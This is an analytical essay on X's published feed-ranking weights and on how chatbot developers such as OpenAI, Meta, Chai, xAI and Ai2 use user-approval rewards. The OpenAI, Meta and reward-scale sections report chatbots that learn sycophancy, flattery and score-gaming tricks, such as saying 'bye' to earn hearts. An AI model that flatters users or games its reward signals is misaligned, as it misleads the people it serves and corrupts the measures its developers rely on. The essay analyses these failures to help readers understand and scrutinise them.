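Soon after the release, people divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Readers of the 2023 table had made the same mistake, and a long comment in the new code explains the error. The weights still multiply the predicted chances that one user will take each action, not counts of those actions, so a hundred actual reports don't subtract 23,400 points from a post's score.

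Those reports could still do damage in other ways, because the model learns from past behaviour and moderators or safety systems may act on complaints. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* therefore claims only that the published formula has no fixed penalty per report, not that organised mass reporting has no effect.

The mistake is easy to slip back into. *X published the real rules of reach* begins by explaining that the feed uses predictions instead of counts, but a few paragraphs later it says that one report or mute outweighs many likes.

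Even a correct reading of the weights doesn't show how much X values each action. According to another comment in the code, the weights also reflect how often people take each action, as Twitter's did in 2023. A copied link may have 40 times the weight of a like partly because people rarely copy links.

This may also explain why blocking an author has a smaller penalty than muting one, although blocking seems harsher. Users may block more often than they mute, or X may think a block is better evidence about the author than about the post. The table is consistent with both explanations.

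### How the weights drifted after August

X has kept changing the weights. The penalty for "not interested" reportedly went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. Someone following only that weight would conclude that X was getting steadily tougher on posts people don't want.

But the weight on a like rose too, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty equaled 43.2 / 0.5 = 86.4 likes in August and 55.72 / 0.708 = 78.7 in December. These are ratios of weights, so a "like" here is one the model predicts with certainty, not one a post has received. The penalty grew by 29% in absolute terms but shrank by 9% relative to a like.

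Only relative changes affect the order of posts by weighted sum. If X doubled every weight, every sum would double and the posts would stay in the same order. Unfortunately there isn't one relative change to report, because the other weights moved differently:

| Signal | August | Early December | "Not interested" penalty as a multiple of this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | fell from 86 to 79 |
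| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 | rose from 108 to 203 |
| Copied link | 20 | 20 | rose from 2.2 to 2.8 |

Whether X became tougher therefore depends on how else people respond to a post. In a made-up example, two posts each have a 0.1% chance that the user marks them "not interested". The user has a 10% chance of liking the first and a 0.25% chance of copying a link to the second. With the August weights, both posts score 0.05 − 0.0432 = 0.0068. With the December weights, the first scores 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.0151 and the second scores 0.05 − 0.0557 = −0.0057. The first post's score more than doubles despite the larger penalty, while the second post falls into the group that X ranks below everything else.

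The "468 likes" figure also changed, although the weight for a report was still −234 in December. With a like weighted at 0.708, the figure becomes 234 / 0.708, or about 331.

Readers can't tell from the numbers why X changed them. The first two increases in the "not interested" penalty were exactly 10% each, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a new calculation of how often people press the button. The rise in the weight on likes could mean that X values likes more or that likes have become rarer. The balance of the feed can also shift while every weight stays the same, if X retrains the model and its predictions change. YouTube's engineers had measured such a shift when they changed their model but kept the weights fixed.

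A weight also might not apply to every post. Code that X published in the autumn reportedly labels posts that fish for replies and removes their points for predicted replies. The public code doesn't include the last switch that turns this on, so readers of the table can't tell whether predicted replies to such a post count for 5 points or nothing.

Still, people can follow this drift only because X has been publishing the changes, which it mostly didn't do after 2023. The public weights are now a much better guide to what X says it is running than Twitter's table was a few months after its release.

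### Do the new weights discourage ragebait?

Ragebait is content designed to make people angry enough to respond. Social Media Today drew on an analysis of the August weights by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. It concluded that divisive posts still work but are "a risky bet" because reports and blocks bring such large penalties. It added that a penalty applies only for the viewer whose reaction X predicts.

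The second point makes the first much weaker. Suppose one user enjoys arguing and has a 4% chance of replying to an angry post and a 0.05% chance of marking it "not interested". Those two signals add 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 points. Another user hates arguments and has a 0.5% chance of replying and a 1% chance of pressing "not interested", which comes to 0.025 − 0.432, or about −0.41. The feed will tend to show the post to the first user and hide it from the second. The penalties protect people who reject ragebait, but they do little for people who reply to it and never press a negative button.

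A study of this problem appeared in the journal PNAS on 17 August, four days after X released the weights. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether X shows people posts that match their values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their values using a standard scale that covers 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected their For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed.

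A language model fine-tuned on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. They used a rank correlation to compare the result with each participant's own ranking of the values. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

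People had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well. The correlation between a participant's values and those in posts from followed accounts was 0.30 on average. But the correlation with the values that the ranking boosted was −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The finding for Democrats therefore looks solid, but X's ranking may have been roughly neutral for Republicans.

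Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and X then shows them more posts of that kind, their feeds would drift away from their values.

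This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies. If that share applies to the 961, the comparison rests on about 65 replies, divided between the parties. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein gave another possible reason for the gap between the parties: X may have more right-wing content.

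Some coverage claimed more than the paper did. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study found that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The paper's figures show the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of the engagement. The study covers only posts from accounts people follow, so it can't show how X's choice of posts from other accounts affects the match.

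The data are nearly two years older than the August weights. To explain what they saw, Epstein and colleagues cite a reply weight up to 27 times the like weight, a figure from Twitter's 2023 file. They had nothing more recent to cite because X had not substantially updated its public code between July 2023 and the autumn when they collected the feeds. The live weight could easily have changed by then.

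Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of their account. In a post that 404 Media quotes, Bier wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. Bier also said the problem was over. In July X had given predicted replies "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post", which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

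The August code lets readers check half of this. The boost exists, but it adds 15 to a reply's usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as high, not fifteen times. It applies only to original posts by people the user follows who follow back. It doesn't lower the score of a stranger's angry post, but a friend's post may take its place. This could well make feeds calmer. Only X has the data to check whether ragebait fell by about 90%, and Bier gave no supporting figures or definition of ragebait.

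The study and the commentary on the weights don't contradict each other, because Epstein and colleagues measured a feed that X has since rebuilt, and the commentators read a table without measuring any feed. Running the same browser extension on today's feed would be a better test than either, and researchers could do it without X's permission if enough users volunteered.

### The promised inspection of the running system

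Before August, outside researchers could study X's feed either by auditing the incomplete public code, as Bekavac and Mayer did, or by recording what users saw, as in the 2023 experiments and the study by Epstein and colleagues. Neither method could establish that X was using the public code to choose posts.

In July, Musk offered a way to close this gap. He wrote that X would publish its entire codebase, "with no exceptions", after a security review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). X would then invite third parties to examine the running system and confirm that it used the published code.

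There is no public sign that this inspection had taken place by early December. The August release wasn't the entire codebase either, since X described it as the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed. Readers on Slashdot objected within hours of the story appearing there. One expected the general code to be genuine but doubted that X would reveal every control it has over the live system. That distinction seems sensible, because faking a whole codebase would take far more work than changing a setting.

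Users can test a few of the published rules. They can refresh the feed within three minutes and see whether mostly the same posts come back, or check whether an author's later posts rank lower when that author posts several times in a row. If the feed behaves as the code predicts, that is mild evidence that the live system matches the published code. These tests can't verify the weights. If X were actually using −100 for a report instead of −234, some posts would rank higher than they should, but outsiders couldn't tell which ones without the model's predictions.

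Inspectors would therefore need to see both the code and the settings in use, including the switches that X leaves out of the repository. They would also need to repeat the inspection, since X reportedly changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December.

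## What chatbot developers have disclosed about reward signals, 2025 to 2026

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that the chatbot was flattering them, and by Sunday the company could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. Within a week, it published two posts about what went wrong.

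### What OpenAI said about the update

In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

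OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the launch tests covered sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

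*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail about the update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test that followed preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

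The reporters also describe the testers' doubts differently than OpenAI does. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been talking about the risk for a while, so both accounts may be accurate. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would probably think the testers' worries were vaguer than they were.

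### Why the missing weight matters

The posts show that OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward and that this reward probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI didn't say how much weight the ratings had, what scale it scored them on, how many it used, whose they were, or how much of the training used them. It also didn't explain what the primary reward signal was.

An example with invented numbers shows why the weight matters. Suppose that ChatGPT can answer a question candidly or flatteringly. The candid answer scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on predicted approval, meaning the estimated chance of a thumbs-up. The flattering answer scores 0.7 on quality and 0.8 on approval. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, the reward is

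R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The candid answer then earns 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering one earns 0.7 + 0.1w. The two are equal when w is 0.4.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.72 | Candour |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.76 | Flattery |

Training pushes the model towards the candid answer, which users like less, when the weight on approval is below 0.4, and away from it when the weight is above 0.4. The formula also shows how a new signal can weaken an old one without anyone changing how the old one works, since any weight given to approval reduces the weight on quality.

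To predict which answer training would favour, readers would need to know the scale of each score as well as the weight. If OpenAI scored approval from 0 to 10 and left quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers would score 5 and 8 on approval, and training would favour flattery once w exceeded 0.0625. A weight of 0.1 would therefore favour flattery on this scale, but candour if approval were scored from 0 to 1. The threshold also depends on who gives the ratings. If the raters were less fond of flattery and gave the flattering answer 0.65 for approval instead of 0.8 on the 0 to 1 scale, w would have to exceed about 0.57 for training to favour flattery.

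Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave user approval a large weight or whether a small weight was enough to upset the balance between reward signals. A company could fix the first problem by capping the weight, but the second would require testing for sycophancy after every change, including changes that have nothing to do with user feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified the first problem as giving too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. In its public explanation, which it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes. If the reporting is right, that weight is the most important number in the episode, and OpenAI has never published it.

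### The A/B test as a second vote for approval

User approval affected the April update in two places, the training reward and the A/B test. Either one alone can produce a flattering chatbot. Suppose w is 0.2 in the example, so training favours candour, but engineers have a second candidate model that gives the flattering answer. If they launch whichever model gets more thumbs-up ratings in an A/B test, the flattering one wins by 80% to 50%.

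After the rollback, OpenAI said in its first post that it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its second post, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looked good. The second promise is easier to check in principle, because OpenAI could publish the sycophancy results for each release. The first depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction, which it didn't explain. YouTube has at least described the survey behind its satisfaction model.

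### How long OpenAI had been training on user signals

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that April seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs ratings in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's posts don't settle whether it was the first time. In the first post, the company described thumbs ratings as one of the user signals it already used to teach its models, but in the second it called the rating reward "additional" and said that the update introduced it.

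Later reporting suggests that user preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before that update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in a December Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that training on user signals had given GPT-4o what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily users. According to further passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes in a post with the same title, ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

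According to the same passages, OpenAI trained early versions of GPT-4o heavily on these signals, but those versions did not improve much on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals because users liked the model, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI's second post mentions side-by-side comparisons only as something the company looks at in A/B tests. If the Journal's account is right, the post disclosed the newest reward signal from users but not an older one that was probably more important.

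This would also help to explain why the rollback only partly worked. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version. OpenAI made that version the default again because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. A later GPT-4o was still available the following winter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire the model on 13 February 2026, that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and that some of them were protesting.

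In early December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues took this to mean relying more on signals such as one-click feedback and less on professionals' judgements of ChatGPT's answers. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers. Rankings there therefore also depend on what users prefer at first sight.

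### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's public statements over the same period are mostly about engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. About the April update, it said that it had "changed how we use feedback", without specifying the change, and that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

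In January 2026, as OpenAI prepared to test advertisements, it made a firmer promise. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it wrote "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and pledged that advertisements would not influence answers. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promise about time spent would be harder to keep than the others. That seems right, because a service with advertisements beneath its answers can show more of them when people ask more questions. By May 2026, OpenAI was planning to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

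The promise also covers only time spent, not how often people return. In the August post, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Someone who replaces one 90-minute session a week with ten minutes every day spends 20 minutes less a week on ChatGPT but becomes a daily user. A company could raise its number of daily users this way and still truthfully say it doesn't optimise for time spent.

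Press reports suggest that OpenAI cares a great deal about daily use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI had spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it without bringing back the old problems.

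None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. A goal for daily users isn't a reward signal, and a company can pursue such a goal by making its product faster or more accurate. But "optimize" could refer to the rewards in training, the results that decide which model wins an A/B test, or the targets that managers set for their teams. OpenAI hasn't said which the promise covers, and the reporting raises the most doubt about the last two.

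Some evidence suggests that heavy chatbot use is a warning sign. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that using ChatGPT caused the harm. But it does mean that a rise in daily use is an unreliable sign that users are doing well.

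OpenAI also publishes the *Model Spec* (2025), a long document about how its models should behave. The 27 October version has a section called "No other objectives", which forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for their own sake. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. Anyone can ask ChatGPT that question and see whether its answer follows the guidance.

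This rule covers what the model pursues, not what OpenAI rewards during training. A model can learn to flatter from thumbs-up ratings without aiming to increase OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the section more broadly, as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The October version of the section doesn't mention time on the site, and the word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

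In its March post, OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it is not a complete account of training. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. With the post, OpenAI also released test scenarios that let people compare the models with the rules. These help to show the effects of the training rewards but don't reveal the rewards themselves. The April update had already shown that training can depart from the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy at the time OpenAI trained and launched a sycophantic model.

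User data can affect training even when no one presses a feedback button. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI has also worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for evaluating long conversations. It hasn't said whether it uses scores from those rubrics as rewards or only to test finished models.

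### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's competitors have said less about specific failures, but each has described some part of how it trains or uses feedback.

Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. It instructs Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or user reliance. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The public can therefore read a text that influences some of the rewards. Anthropic didn't say how much those rankings count compared with other rewards, and the constitution alone doesn't show how Claude applies it when comparing two answers.

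In February 2026 Anthropic also promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, partly because they would give the company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. This promise is easier to verify than OpenAI's promise about time spent, because users would notice an advertisement. Keeping advertisements out removes one motive for rewarding engagement, but subscriptions also depend on people coming back.

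Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two kinds of reward, one based on results that a computer can verify and the other on a generative model's judgements. On the Gemini app's privacy page, Google tells users that it may use their chats and feedback to improve its models, and that human reviewers see some of them. Such pages show what a company is permitted to do with the data, but not whether it uses a thumbs-up as a reward, as an example for fine-tuning or only as a metric to monitor.

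Meta announced in October 2025 that, starting that December, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its other apps. A chat can therefore become a ranking signal for a feed. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how the same conversations might affect the chatbot's own rewards.

xAI gave a little more detail when it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It said it had used advanced reasoning models as reward models to judge answers for qualities such as style, personality and helpfulness. It had also quietly given early versions to some users for two weeks, and people preferred the new model's answers to the old one's about 65% of the time. In xAI's own safety tests, however, the rate of sycophancy rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the new version that reasons before it answers, and to 0.23 for the one that doesn't.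 xAI didn't say whether the training rewards caused the increase. Still, this is what one would expect to see if users, or models trained to imitate their taste, prefer somewhat flattering answers, and it is to xAI's credit that readers can compare the two results.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Two companies have published the details of rewards they built from live user signals. The older case is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say openly that they wanted to increase engagement.

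Chai's researchers tried three ways of labelling a chatbot's reply as good or bad:

- The reply was good if the user kept talking. In the simplest version, one further message was enough.
- The reply was bad if the user asked the chatbot to try again.
- The reply was good if the user gave it a high star rating. Chai asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

The first rule counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even if the user left satisfied or had to leave for an unrelated reason. That may be tolerable for an entertainment app, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot people use for tasks.

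The researchers trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, four in some tests, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself didn't change, so the reward worked more like a feed's ranking weights than like the rewards in OpenAI's training.

In A/B tests, the best reward model made conversations up to 70% longer than they were with the same chatbot and no reward model. In a longer test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, it increased the share who came back by more than 30%. With 24 million labelled replies instead of 62,000, the increase in conversation length reached about 50%, although part of that came from giving the reward model more of each conversation as input.

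Chai's disclosure is generous. The company released the models, the code and a dataset of 50 million partial conversations with their labels, so outsiders could train a similar reward model and see which replies it scores highly. Outsiders couldn't repeat the A/B tests without Chai's users. The paper is a little unfinished, and gives the size of the dataset for its later results as "X M samples". It doesn't report whether the people who talked for longer were better off.

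### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta's 2025 experiment with heart reactions went further than Chai's because the reward changed the model itself. The experiment increased hearts by up to 28% and made the chatbot say "bye" more often. Han and colleagues published the three reward weights, the amount of data and the training method, and explained why they had chosen hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would come back. The researchers looked at new users' first day and at whether they were still active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Because a heart looks like a sign of satisfaction, a company could tell the public it rewards "user satisfaction"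 while using a signal it chose partly for its link to engagement.

The connection is weaker than it looks from those percentages. The strongest version of the reward added about 0.028 percentage points to the share of messages with a heart. The correlation doesn't prove that hearts caused people to stay, and even if they did, an increase that small would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The friendlier tone might keep people coming back for other reasons, but Han and colleagues don't report whether it did.

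They also proposed using predicted hearts to decide which models to launch. They scored answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that A/B tests later found, so Meta could predict fairly well, before any user saw a new model, whether it would get more or fewer hearts. The researchers recommended blocking models predicted to get fewer, as long as other checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety stayed in place.

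This would count user approval twice, as OpenAI's April update did. It might also work less well on models trained to raise the score, because these can learn tricks the ten earlier versions didn't have. The researchers found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so a model could earn a better score by ending conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

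The reward had other weaknesses. People rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model also seemed poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone is most welcome and flattery could probably do the most harm.

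Han and colleagues suggest a better design but didn't test it. The heart reward would count only when an answer also scored high on helpfulness. The paper documents the experiment well, but it doesn't report whether Meta made any of the three versions the default, so it doesn't show which rewards shaped the chatbot people use now.

### Ai2's open recipe

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published much more than any of these companies. In November 2024, it released its Tülu 3 models along with the post-training data, code, settings and intermediate models. But Ai2 built Tülu 3 on one of Meta's Llama models, whose original training data Meta hadn't released. A year later, Ai2 published the data for the whole process of training Olmo 3, from the first training text to the final rewards.

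Tülu 3 discloses how its developers weighted different qualities when choosing between answers. In one stage, they asked GPT-4o to rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. They averaged the four ratings with equal weight, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one in a training pair. For example, an answer that gets 5 for helpfulness and for following instructions but 3 for honesty and for truthfulness averages 4. It loses to an answer that gets 5 for honesty and 4 for everything else, which averages 4.25. Readers can do this arithmetic for any answer, and if they think honesty should count double, they can change its weight and train the model again.

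In the last stage, the model trained on about 30,000 prompts, mostly mathematics problems and instructions whose results a program can check. It earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A separate penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the earlier model. Ai2 also published the strength of that penalty, which readers need to judge how much the 10 points mattered. OpenAI's posts left this question of scale open.

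One part of Ai2's recipe is still closed, because outsiders can't inspect why GPT-4o, which did the rating, scored one answer above another. They can read only the instructions it received and the pairs that resulted. If GPT-4o favored flattering answers, its ratings could have passed some of that bias to Tülu 3. People can look for signs of this in the published pairs, for example by counting how often the preferred answer is the one that praises the user.

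Disclosure was also much easier for Ai2. Some of its prompts came from real conversations that people had agreed to share, but it had no thumbs-up ratings from hundreds of millions of users to turn into a reward. OpenAI couldn't publish its equivalent data in the same way without exposing private chats. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but not to withhold the weight on user approval, its scale or the number of training steps that used it.

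## Comparing reward signals with ranking weights, and testing them from outside

Most chatbot developers, like YouTube and Meta with their feeds, name some of the signals they use but rarely say how much each one counts. How far the lessons from feeds apply to chatbots depends on how similar training rewards are to feed ranking, and on what outsiders can learn by testing a chatbot.

### Where the comparison holds

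The closest thing to a ranked feed among chatbots may be the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind them through 15 versions with the stated goal of raising engagement. Meta measured how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much they used them if they used them at all ("depth"). In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions launched after July 2024 beat the model then in use, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

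As in a feed, the scoring drew on several signals. The main reward model learned from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Smaller models predicted what the user would do next, such as sending another message within ten minutes or reacting with a thumbs-up. None of these signals measures whether the conversation helped the user, just as Facebook's comment predictions didn't measure whether a post did. The process also kept changing, as ranking formulas do. Meta switched its training method, revised the questions it asked annotators and, after one bad version, limited how hard it pushed the model towards a high score.

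Someone who saw only a list of this system's signals would get both their number and their role wrong. Nie and colleagues name five user signals they tried and describe a combined reward without giving its weights. They explain later that Meta ended up using only two of the five, and used them to choose examples for the model to imitate, not as direct rewards.

### Where it breaks down

A feed can promote only existing posts, but a chatbot in training can shift towards answers it rarely gave before. Chai's method, in which the app shows the best of four replies, falls between the two. If the model writes a certain flattering reply 1% of the time, about 4% of sets of four will include it, so picking the best of four can't show it more often than that. Training has no such limit, because each update makes the reply more common in the next round.

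How common it becomes depends on more than the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled so that the chances add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

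In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.6 on approval, the candid answer scored 0.66 and the flattering one 0.76. Suppose these are the only two possible answers and the starting model flatters 20% of the time.

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 97% |

The signals, weights and scores are the same in every row. A feed ranks a post that scores 0.76 above one that scores 0.66, but training with the same gap in scores can leave a model almost unchanged or produce one that nearly always flatters.

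Unlike with ranking weights, the overall scale of rewards can also affect the result. X could double all its ranking weights without changing the order of posts by weighted sum. But if a developer doubles both rewards in this example and leaves β at 10, the share of flattering answers rises from 40% to 65%. Some training methods cancel the doubling by dividing rewards by their spread within each group, so a reader would need to know the training method as well as the weights to predict the effect.

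Real training only approximates the formula, so the point at which a developer stops training also matters. For example, Meta used its reward models to compare replies from the twelfth version of its character model with those from the previous version. The reward model trained on user traffic rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, against a usual 50% to 65%. The one trained on internal traffic rated them higher only 43.7% of the time, and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies for which the reward was unreliable. Meta now treats a rate above 65% in such comparisons as a warning.

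The choice of prompts had a large effect too. In another test, Meta trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest version and one from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% over the older ones. The signal weights don't account for that difference or reflect the order of the training stages, which can also matter.

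The most important difference for checking is that chatbots don't run a reward formula when someone chats, except in designs like Chai's. An inspector inside X could in principle read the current ranking weights from the live system, while one examining the computers that serve ChatGPT would find a trained model and its standing instructions. To check a statement about rewards, the inspector would need the training records and proof that they belong to that model.

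### Does the feed problem recur in chatbots?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies feeds, told Engadget that many of the challenges in recommendation systems appear in a very similar form in generative AI. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who also studies feeds, said AI companies optimise their models for engagement because it makes money, at the expense of truth and users' mental health.

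Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had made a related prediction in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They expected chatbot companies to learn from users through repeated rounds of release and retraining, as recommendation systems already do, because the commercial reasons are similar. The prediction has held up fairly well, given what OpenAI later disclosed about thumbs ratings and what Meta did with its characters.

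Lazzaroni's version is too broad, though. Much of a chatbot's training now uses rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests, and flattery doesn't help there. Developers also have reasons of their own to distrust user signals. Even Meta's team, which wanted engagement, decided its models of user behaviour were unsuitable as direct rewards. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the thumbs model scored long answers above questions. As with hearts, they also tend to press it on friendly goodbyes, so the model learned to score flattery highly.

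Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the rater who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, however, reveal a good deal about the person who may rate the answer.

The case against comparing reward signals with ranking weights is therefore strong for mathematics and coding, but much weaker for relationship advice and companionship, where no program can check the answer and Meta's heart reward had its largest effects.

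### Why answers alone can't identify a reward

Suppose company A rewards predicted thumbs-up ratings, scoring the flattering answer 0.8 and the candid one 0.5. Company B pays raters to compare the two answers and uses no user feedback. Its raters choose the flattering answer 57% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.3.

The difference in reward between the answers is 0.3 at both companies. If both start with the model that flatters 20% of the time and train with a β of 10, their models will end up flattering 83% of the time. Company B can truthfully say it doesn't train on user feedback, but nobody could tell the two chatbots apart by talking to them.

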